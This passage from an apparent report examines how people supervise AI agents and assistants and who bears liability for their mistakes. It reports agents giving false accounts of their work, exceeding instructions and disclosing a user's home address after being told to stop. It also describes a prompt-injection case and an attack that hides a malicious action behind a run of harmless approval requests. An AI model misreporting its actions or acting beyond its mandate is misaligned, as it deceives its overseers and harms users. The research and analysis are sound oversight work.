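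With the new display, participants who found an error took about 230 seconds, compared with 271 before. Those who missed one were more confident, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. Twelve people are too few to estimate the size of either effect precisely, and the time saving could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is still worrying, because users who feel sure stop looking for errors. One likely cause of the rise is that the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong.

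### Checks that miss the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found confidence an equally poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom had realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One realised this when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The main experiment had 36 participants, who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a test, and in two it contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants were told in the instructions that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

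Participants fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 usable cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test, but much of it could not have exposed the fault. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants looked into a relevant risk in 40 cases and produced evidence of the fault in 35, but in five of those 35 they didn't realize what the evidence meant.

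People fixed 28% of the faults in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall average depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

Seeing a test fail seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at most. If the pattern holds, users of an assistant that is nearly always right will usually not be on the lookout for a mistake when it makes one.

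The percentages probably don't apply to personal assistants. A traveller can spot the wrong date on a ticket without training, whereas finding the refund fault took programming skill. But a user can't test a message to a real buyer without sending it, the way a programmer can rerun code with a test case. Users will probably still need to think of what might have gone wrong and then look for evidence of that particular problem.

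### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs meant to mislead users, such as a pre-ticked box that allows the sharing of personal data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video, each with a different dark pattern. Twenty-two participants did eight of the tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. They could pause or skip a recording, and letting it play on counted as approval.

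Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. Among people supervising an assistant, 80% avoided a pre-ticked box, compared with 33% of people working alone. But when a site misleadingly implied that they had to register, 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone. Each of these percentages is based on about 11 people.

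Another problem is that the study compared a supervised agent with a person working alone. Measuring what supervision adds would require comparing the same agent with and without supervision. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the tricks by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In those five tasks, where human judgement mattered most, supervisors avoided the trick between 25% and 82% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore be due to Operator.

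Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why Operator had made a choice, which left them less time to examine the website. In real use, they might have looked harder because real money was at stake, but they might also have been doing something else while Operator worked.

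### Can users rely on what the assistant tells them?

Reading the assistant's own report is much quicker than checking its work. After adding garlic puffs and fries to the order, one participant in the pizza errand read the agent's log instead of checking the cart. The participant believed the log, which listed three items, but the cart contained only two.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Where a report recorded how the agent responded to the harm, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

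People tend to post about spectacular failures, so these figures don't show how often agents give false reports in ordinary use. The reports also date from February 2024 to March 2026, and the models have changed since. Still, some experienced users sometimes doubt that agents are doing what they claim. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and 63% of those surveyed reported such doubts.

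Users would still struggle to notice and stop an assistant's mistakes if the model were better behaved. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the reasoning an agent presents may not reflect what drove its actions. This may have happened when Muse explained how it had seen a journalist's messages and Meta said the explanation was wrong.

False reports from an assistant matter most when they are about what it accessed. If an assistant reads a one-time login code in its user's email but reports that the user supplied it, the user has no reason to reconsider the email permission, and the assistant can do the same thing again. If the user could see the mail service's own record of which messages the assistant opened, they could tell that the report was false.

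### Approval fatigue

If an assistant asks before each action, the user doesn't have to reconstruct events later, but this only works if the user reads the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, and people may be reluctant to admit that they approve requests without reading them.

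Usage figures avoid that problem but are hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its programming tool approve 97% of permission requests. A perfectly attentive user would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic also reports that auto mode, which lets Claude Code work for longer without asking, did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in long uninterrupted runs, but the result is plausible because manual review by tired users is not hard to match.

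The file damage reports give some idea of what happens when people give up on reviewing. According to Zhong and colleagues, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 cases. In 31 cases, the user was asked for approval but had difficulty judging the request because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script authorises everything in it, even if the request doesn't show what the script does.

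If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking for approval more often could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026) modelled this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, some of them dangerous. A program scores each action for risk and either allows it or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, called their capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would therefore catch a dangerous action at the 45th request 60% of the time.

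For that reviewer, the safest policy was to refer 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Referring every action let 57% of them through. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy was to refer 72% of the actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% for referring every action.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the program referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time, because the reviewer was worn out by the time the malicious action arrived. When it referred only 26%, the attack failed.

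No human took part in the simulation, and the result follows almost directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as Turan acknowledges. Real values for the capacity would have to come from experiments with people.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, where one session can produce hundreds of approval requests. An assistant booking a restaurant might ask only twice, so fatigue should set in more slowly with errands, unless the user hands over a whole inbox. But programmers are paid to understand the commands they approve, unlike someone using an assistant to sell a keyboard.

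### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents built on Anthropic's models. New users of Claude Code gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, Blockchain News reported. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

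One encouraging reading is that people learn to stop approving every step and to intervene when something looks wrong, which is a better use of their attention. This would suit the tracking condition, which doesn't require users to approve every step.

But some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals, because users who have switched on automatic approval no longer review each request and have to interrupt in order to object. An agent that doesn't stop to ask also does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. Anthropic notes that part of the shift to automatic approval may reflect people changing a setting to suit themselves, since Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Without knowing how many mistakes the interruptions prevented, we can't tell whether experienced users had more control or less.

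Programmers often have Claude Code open while it works, so they can interrupt it, but Muse keeps working after its user closes the app. Matt Robb approved actions automatically, as experienced users do, but he didn't have their habit of watching the assistant work. On the evening of the keyboard sale, his screen showed nothing that he could interrupt.

### Why approving each step is not approving the whole

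Even a user who reads every request carefully can approve a series of steps that together do something they have forbidden. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions that an attacker hid in one of the documents lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

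Nothing in that request looks wrong. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file has an ordinary name. To see the problem, the user would have to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier and connect that to their instruction about totals.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval request that shows the user the combined effect of the agent's steps. It quotes the original instruction, names the exact file and recipient, and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. Each part of the statement links to a record of what the agent did. Separate software keeps that record, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

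In one experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about email, documents and purchasing, half of them about unsafe actions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request. These tasks are much closer to a personal assistant's work than programming is.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
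| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by about another 8 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4. The new format also did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and the same number with the consequence statement.

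In ordinary use, far fewer than half of all requests would be unsafe. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the short description, they would approve five or six unsafe actions and refuse about 82 legitimate ones. With the consequence statement, they would approve two or three unsafe actions and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. The consequence statement would therefore lead to about 19 more needless refusals for each additional unsafe action it prevented. That is worthwhile if the danger is a leaked set of accounts, but not if it is slightly overpaying for lunch. People would probably also grow less watchful if nearly every request were harmless.

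Software can take over some of this work when the user's instruction is definite enough. In a separate test, the same monitoring software blocked any action that would break the instruction or had an incomplete history. Two small AI models were each attacked in 120 runs. Without the block, they carried out 52 and 58 unauthorised actions. With it, they carried out 6 and 7, but each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

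A permission request that included the possible consequences would have suited the keyboard sale well. Robb saw "Allow Always". He might have chosen differently if the screen had also shown that buyers who messaged about the keyboard could receive his home address.

### Stopping an assistant

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt began to tighten around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, passengers walked past a clearly marked stop button and nobody pressed it. He died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the case to argue that stopping a machine takes much more than a button. Somebody must be able to interrupt the right thing, have the authority to do so, and have evidence that it is time to act. It must also be settled whose knowledge counts as evidence.

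An escalator is easier to stop than an AI agent because anyone can see the danger and is allowed to press the stop button. Stopping one part of an agent may leave others running, and the person with the authority to stop it may not know that anything is wrong. Robb, for example, didn't know on the evening of the sale.

Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. In cases where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, Perez found that informational, economic and societal harms mostly continued for lack of legal authority or an institution to exercise it. The technical means were mostly missing in cases involving physical harms or AI agents.

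The 80% doesn't measure how often attempts to stop an AI system fail, because collections of incidents contain harms, and an assistant whose user stopped it in time would probably never appear in one. The incidents also involve AI of all kinds, and some harms, such as a defamatory article, are complete before anyone could react. Two language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a human expert would be. The difference between kinds of harm is more informative than the 80%. It suggests that a new law giving users a right to stop their assistants would achieve little until providers build a reliable way to stop them.

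In a survey by Salerno and colleagues of people who use agents at work, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it is working, and 52% said they check the result afterwards. Checking afterwards is often soon enough for a programmer, because the faulty code hasn't reached a customer yet, but an email sent by a personal assistant may have reached its recipient before the user checks it.

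### Fewer requests, spending limits, delays and undo

If people can't examine everything, the obvious remedy is to ask them less often. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that asks the user to approve access to particular files instead of each command. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed permission 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it succeeded on 99% and 98% of tasks, respectively. But an automatic program gave all the permissions, so the test shows that an agent can manage with fewer requests, not that people read the remaining ones more carefully.

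Reducing the number of approval requests by having users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily make users safer. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer cases of the agent overstepping its authority than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. When participants could decide in advance, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision.

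Spending limits still work when nobody is paying attention. A user with a limit of 100 euros a month can approve every purchase without looking and lose no more than 100 euros a month. But the limit has to cover everything of value. If the software checks only card payments, an assistant could spend the user's store credit on a swimsuit without triggering the limit or an approval request. A spending limit also does not stop an assistant from disclosing the user's home address.

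Delays give the user time to object. An assistant could hold each email for ten minutes and notify the user before sending it. If the user sees half of these notices in time and spots half of the mistakes in the emails they see, they catch a quarter of all mistakes. That makes the delay worthwhile for a letter of resignation, but hardly for a reply about a keyboard's condition. A user who doesn't object also hasn't necessarily agreed, since they may have been asleep. A short hold on "Yep, I'm here!" with an alert would still have helped, because Robb would have learned that someone was waiting outside.

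Where it is possible, undo is the most promising of the four remedies because the user doesn't have to predict anything. YoloFS keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts them, and after each command it shows the agent which files have changed. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the tasks without YoloFS, but noticed and reversed it in 8 when using YoloFS. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the original files were safe because nobody had accepted the changes.

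In those three cases, the user's final review would be the only safeguard, and the studies of finished work give little reason to rely on it. In one task, a routine-looking release included deleting a folder of source code, and a hurried user might accept that as readily as the agent did. Still, the user would have to review only once, at the end, and could see the actual changes.

Some actions cannot be undone. In 40% of the file damage cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the losses, and restoring files does not make a leaked password secret again. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files. A personal assistant could likewise ask only before actions that cannot be undone. Muse could then have answered questions about the keyboard on its own, but it would have had to ask Robb before first giving a buyer his address.

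## Can an assistant's agreements be undone, and who answers for them?

Software can restore a deleted file without anyone's consent, but undoing a purchase is harder because the seller has relied on it. The user needs either the seller's consent or a legal rule that overrides the seller's refusal. The first question is whether the assistant's agreement bound the user at all.

### When software binds its user

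In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). A uniform act is only a proposal until a state passes it, but the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted this one, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The act calls software that acts without human review an "electronic agent", a term unrelated to the agents of agency law. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. If Matt Robb had been selling his keyboard in Boston, he couldn't have escaped a deal with Usman just by saying he had never heard of Usman.

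The act also lets individuals avoid the effect of an error they made in dealing with the other side's software, as set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. A typical case is a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a site that offers no chance to correct the order. The shopper must tell the seller promptly and can't keep the goods. This rule does little for people with AI assistants, because their own software usually makes the mistake. Robb did make an error himself, but in dealing with his own assistant.

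The Code of Virginia's *Electronic error; consumer defenses* gives consumers a separate defence for errors in a message they create using an information processing system, if nobody provided a reasonable way to detect and correct the errors. A message composed by an assistant might fit that wording. But the defence is part of a statute on computer information, such as software licences, so it probably wouldn't help someone whose assistant ordered the wrong sofa.

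### Model rules for an assistant's own mistakes

Newer texts deal with mistakes by the user's own software, but they are models for legislators and bind nobody until a country enacts them.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 by the UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025), treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own, so whatever a system does must count as the action of a person or company. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who that is, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules. Otherwise, the action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result surprised them.

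An optional article softens this. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Suppose a household's assistant orders 400 printer cartridges instead of 4. The user could not have expected that, and the shop should have suspected a mistake. If the assistant orders 4 cartridges that don't fit the printer, the user may be just as surprised, but the shop has no reason to suspect anything and can insist on the sale. The article therefore covers absurd mistakes but not plausible ones. As assistants improve, a growing share of their mistakes will probably be plausible.

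The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts proposals for legislators, has gone further for consumers. Its members adopted model rules on 15 April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules separate the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from the contract the consumer makes with a shop through the assistant. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that, under the rules, suppliers must build in a confirmation or a chance to object, or let consumers opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's if those actions depart from reasonable expectations.

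That might help the buyer of cartridges that don't fit. But the shop could lose a sale because of software it didn't choose and couldn't inspect. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang raised the question of fairness to traders, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules could hold back innovation. Participants also discussed the idea that suppliers are best placed to avoid the risk. If they are, the law could let the consumer cancel and make the supplier cover the shop's loss.

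Both texts depend on what counts as unexpected, and there is no agreed definition. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, offers businesses three definitions to choose from. The first covers outcomes outside the purposes stated in the contract, the second covers outcomes the parties could not reasonably have expected, and the third covers outcomes that deviate from limits the user set. The choice can decide a case. If a user asks for a hotel room they can cancel and the assistant books a non-refundable one, it has clearly deviated from the user's limits. But people book non-refundable rooms every day, so the hotel could argue that the booking was reasonable to expect.

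The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that existing consumer law makes them responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. Breaking that law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Most of the guidance concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers, but one example is a company whose agent finds deals for people, which is close to what Meta does with Muse. The guidance requires accurate results and clear disclosure of links with sellers, but it doesn't settle who pays for a mistaken purchase. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) lists liability for acting "outside customer instructions" among the safeguards for an imaginary shopping assistant, but only as an illustration.

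| Text | Status | Position of a user whose assistant makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Binding in states that have enacted it | Can't escape a contract just because nobody reviewed it; the rule on errors covers the user's own slips |
| UNCITRAL model law | Model | Has to answer for the action, unless the country adopts the optional article and both its conditions hold |
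| European Law Institute's rules | Model | May escape if the assistant departed from reasonable expectations |
| CMA guidance | Explains binding UK consumer law | Can hold a business to account for the business's own AI agent |

### The $30,000 speaking slot

Sebastian Heyneman, who founded a startup in San Francisco, told an AI agent to get him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells the story from the New York Times without saying whether he had to pay. The agent came from Tasklet, which automates routine business tasks. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions.

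Heyneman had asked for a slot and the agent found one. An organiser who deals with executives all day would have little reason to think the price would surprise a speaker, so Heyneman would probably not meet the second condition of UNCITRAL's optional article. Rules that protect only consumers might not help him either, because he was acting for his business.

On the other hand, an instruction to find an opportunity isn't obviously an instruction to buy one. A human assistant would have told Heyneman the price before agreeing to it. The argument that the agent lacked authority is stronger against Tasklet than against the organiser, who couldn't see what Heyneman had typed.

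### Authorised but wrong

Even when a contract stands, a cardholder can sometimes get the money back through the bank. Under US law, a credit card charge is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it, as when a thief uses a stolen card. Other protections cover billing errors, such as a charge for goods that never arrived.

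A mistaken purchase by an authorised assistant is neither theft nor a failure by the seller. The user gave the assistant permission to buy things, and the seller delivered what it ordered. The bank has some reason to refuse a refund. It never saw the user's instructions, and if customers could reverse any purchase by calling it a misunderstanding, sellers would lose money whenever customers simply changed their minds.

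Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks have warned consumers to be careful about the permissions they give shopping assistants, according to KSL, a broadcaster in Utah. The banks say that if an authorised assistant misunderstands its user, the user may have to pay. Kiplinger compares this to lending someone a credit card. If they buy the wrong thing, the bank still sees a purchase that the cardholder allowed. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records that the US congressman Bill Foster asked in June 2026 whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent.

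The position in the UK is unsettled too. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a card company share the seller's liability for breach of contract or misrepresentation on purchases costing between £100 and £30,000. The consumer group Which? has said it isn't yet known whether Section 75 or chargeback, the card networks' own refund process, would cover purchases made through an AI platform, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). Even if Section 75 applies, it wouldn't help when the seller has done nothing wrong.

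A cautious bank might also block all payments instructed by AI agents, which would prevent useful purchases as well as mistaken ones. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has asked firms to consider whether they should accept such payments, and what liabilities that could create, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

American Express has announced that it "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error", CBS News reported. The cover applies to purchases through specified agents, whose identity the company verifies. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider currently offering such protection. On paper, it covers losses that involve neither theft nor a seller's failure. Its value depends on what American Express counts as an error, and the company can recognise an error only by comparing the purchase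 with what the customer asked for. It therefore needs a trustworthy record of the customer's instructions.

### Records of what the user allowed

PYMNTS gives the example of someone who tells an AI agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The user has approved a budget, but the agent may also accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the cost across several charges. Often nobody keeps a record that separates the user's decisions from the agent's.

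The Legal Context Protocol aims to provide one. It records the terms the merchant offered and those the agent accepted, and it pauses expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. In the holiday example, the record would show that the agent had accepted the non-refundable fare by itself.

A payment mandate directly limits what an agent can spend. In November 2026, an AI agent bought nine mini margherita pizzas from Papa John's in a test supervised by the Financial Conduct Authority. Lloyds Bank had agreed a mandate that capped spending per transaction and per month, and the agent received no account security details, Media Drum World reports. The customer could easily dispute a payment above either cap, because they never authorised it.

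But nine pizzas with the wrong topping would cost the same as nine with the right one, and the mandate would cover both. Francesco Simoneschi of TrueLayer, the payment firm involved, reportedly confirmed that existing buyer protection would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product. It is less clear how that protection would apply if the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered.

Better records also won't always help the user. If the log shows that the user approved a non-refundable fare, their complaint will probably fail, even if they approved it without thinking. Each purchase that the protocol halts also adds to the approval requests that wear users out.

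### One disputed hotel booking

An invented example shows where a complaint can stall. Nadia lets her assistant book hotels for up to £300 without asking. She tells it to book a room in Edinburgh for a weekend in May, but only one she can cancel. A room with free cancellation costs £270, but the assistant books a non-refundable one for £240. In April, Nadia has to cancel because her sister falls ill, and the hotel refuses a refund.

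The hotel can prove that somebody accepted its terms from her account, so she first needs a record of what she told the assistant to do. The assistant's log should contain that instruction, and if the provider gives her the log, the facts are clear.

Next she needs a ground for complaint. The hotel sold the room on the terms it advertised, and the UK right to cancel an online purchase within 14 days doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates. Her card company will probably treat the charge as authorised. Her remaining complaint is against the provider, which failed to follow a clear instruction.

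If the assistant is Meta's Muse, its user is better protected in the UK than in the US. Meta changed its UK terms after talks with the CMA "to make them fairer", according to the regulator's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, quoted in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. El Balad's *بوليتيكو* summarises, in Arabic, Politico's comparison of the two countries' terms. The US terms cap Meta's liability at $250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud. They also exclude liability for an agent's mistaken or unauthorised actions as far as the law allows. The UK terms have no cap and require reasonable skill and care, as British law already does for consumer contracts.

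Nadia has an arguable claim, but nobody has to decide it quickly. The hotel can point to its terms and the card company to her permission. The provider can investigate itself. A court could decide, but few people will sue over £240, and no court has yet ruled on how reasonable skill and care applies to an AI agent. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the UK's digital regulators told businesses in October 2026 to think about who is responsible when an agent goes wrong and how consumers can put things right. That advice doesn't give Nadia anyone to complain to.

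The remedy, by contrast, is simple. If the assistant had obeyed her, she would have got her £270 back, so the mistake cost her £240. (If she had gone to Edinburgh, it would have saved her £30.) Users still need an independent body that must rule on disputes by a deadline. Card networks already handle disputes out of court, and they could add a category for purchases that contradict a recorded instruction and make the assistant's provider pay the refund. American Express's promise partly does this, although the card company pays instead of the provider.

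### What money can't undo

A refund would put Nadia back where she started. Compensation could make up for Usman's wasted evening reasonably well, though he can't get the evening back. Compensation does very little about Robb's address, because a person who has read it can't be made to forget it.

Assistants can make many disclosures of this kind. According to Media Drum World, Reuters found that Meta staff had flagged a message in which Muse included random bank account balances. An assistant may also disclose information about people other than its user. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that an agent with access to an inbox may process data about correspondents who have never used the service. Those people have no contract with the provider and no purchase to cancel.

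Data protection law helps them somewhat. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta is responsible for ensuring that Muse complies with that law. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme, but the regulator is still working out how parts of the law apply to assistants. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, promises guidance in spring 2027 and names changing access permissions as one difficulty.

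Enforcement after a disclosure also has limits. In October 2026, in a case that didn't involve an AI assistant, the ICO reprimanded Staffordshire Police for giving a domestic abuse victim's home address to the alleged abuser. The reprimand may make the police more careful, but it can't make the victim's address secret again.

After a disclosure, a provider can still tell the person affected, ask the recipient to delete the information and stop the assistant from sending it again. Robb asked that the information not be sent again, but Muse didn't comply. Contestability works well for purchases but badly for secrets, so assistants need tighter limits on disclosing information than on spending money.

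### Who ought to answer

The law usually holds the user responsible first. Trade needs some such rule because a shop can't investigate what each customer told their software, so it has to be able to treat an assistant's order as the customer's own. Target already does this, according to PYMNTS. But the rule settles only who must pay the shop. UNCITRAL's guide leaves to other law any claim the user then has against the assistant's provider.

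A user can owe the other party far more than they can recover from the assistant's provider. Suppose Heyneman had used an assistant with terms like Muse's in the US, and the organiser had held him to the deal. He would owe $30,000 and could recover at most $250 unless he proved something like gross negligence. Without that proof, he would lose at least $29,750 because of a decision made by a system he couldn't inspect. He would be a scapegoat, with far more responsibility for the loss than ability to prevent it.

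One could reply that delegating is itself a choice. Nobody made Heyneman use an agent, and he would have benefited if it had found him a free slot. Meta warns users that Muse makes mistakes. Users can also protect themselves, for example by giving an assistant its own bank account with a small balance, as Kiplinger recommends. They would have less reason to take such precautions if they never bore any loss.

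This reply is persuasive for risks that the user could see when they delegated. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel has accepted the risk of a dreary one. The reply is much weaker when the assistant ignores an explicit instruction, because the user delegated on those terms. When Robb let Muse negotiate, he didn't agree to let it go $100 below his minimum.

Providers also change their assistants after users have chosen them. Legal 500 notes that an update that adds a new action or reduces human oversight can change the legal analysis even if the product's purpose stays the same. A person who accepted an assistant that often asked for approval hasn't agreed to one that asks less often.

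Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes a division of responsibility in European law that seems roughly right. The user is responsible for what the assistant does within its mandate, but if the assistant exceeds clear instructions, the claim shifts to the company that supplied it. Even then, under apparent authority, the user can still owe a shop that had good reason to trust the assistant, and the company should reimburse the user.

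There is also a practical argument for making the provider pay. If one purchase in 500 goes wrong and the average loss is £50, covering every loss costs the provider 10 pence per purchase, while a user without that cover would lose an average of £50 when a purchase went wrong. The provider also sees mistakes across millions of purchases and can fix their causes. Careful users would subsidise careless ones, but a small excess, like the one in a car insurance policy, would reduce that problem.

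A more serious objection is that providers might respond by asking users to approve everything, so that each tap moves the liability back to the user. Media Drum World warns shoppers that approving a wrong order may make it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't theirs. Under a fair rule, liability would depend on whether the approval request showed the details that mattered. If Nadia had tapped "approve" on a screen that left out the words "non-refundable", the provider should still pay.

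A merchant should answer for a mistake it causes or takes advantage of. A hotel that hides its cancellation terms has misled the customer, whether a person or an assistant reads the page. A shop whose own AI agent misdescribes the goods has also misled the customer, and under the CMA's guidance the shop can't blame the agent's developer. A seller that ships 400 cartridges to a private house should have asked first. But a merchant that described its product honestly and received a normal order doesn't deserve the loss.

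A company can pay for a loss without deserving blame for it. Insurers do this, and a provider could accept the cost of rare errors on the same basis. Blame depends more on who understood the danger, which tracing is meant to establish. Lee told CBS News that agents are "fundamentally hard to trust" and that Tasklet doesn't recommend using them for shopping, so the company evidently understood the risk. Heyneman's share of the blame for the Davos slot depends partly on whether he had heard the same warning before he typed his request.

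In the keyboard sale, Robb should answer for accepting a permission without finding out what it covered, but not for much else. Meta should answer for the unclear wording, the undercut price and the disclosures after he told Muse to stop. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a marketplace's rules can decide who an assistant's message is attributed to, so Meta, which also runs Facebook Marketplace, could write that rule for its own assistant. Legislators who adopt the model law should probably not allow this in sales between private individuals.

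Usman had no agreement with anyone about Muse, and he gave his bad rating to Robb, who hadn't written the messages. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also addresses suppliers' liability to third parties. A law of that kind could let someone in Usman's position complain directly to the company whose software sent him the message that Robb was at home.
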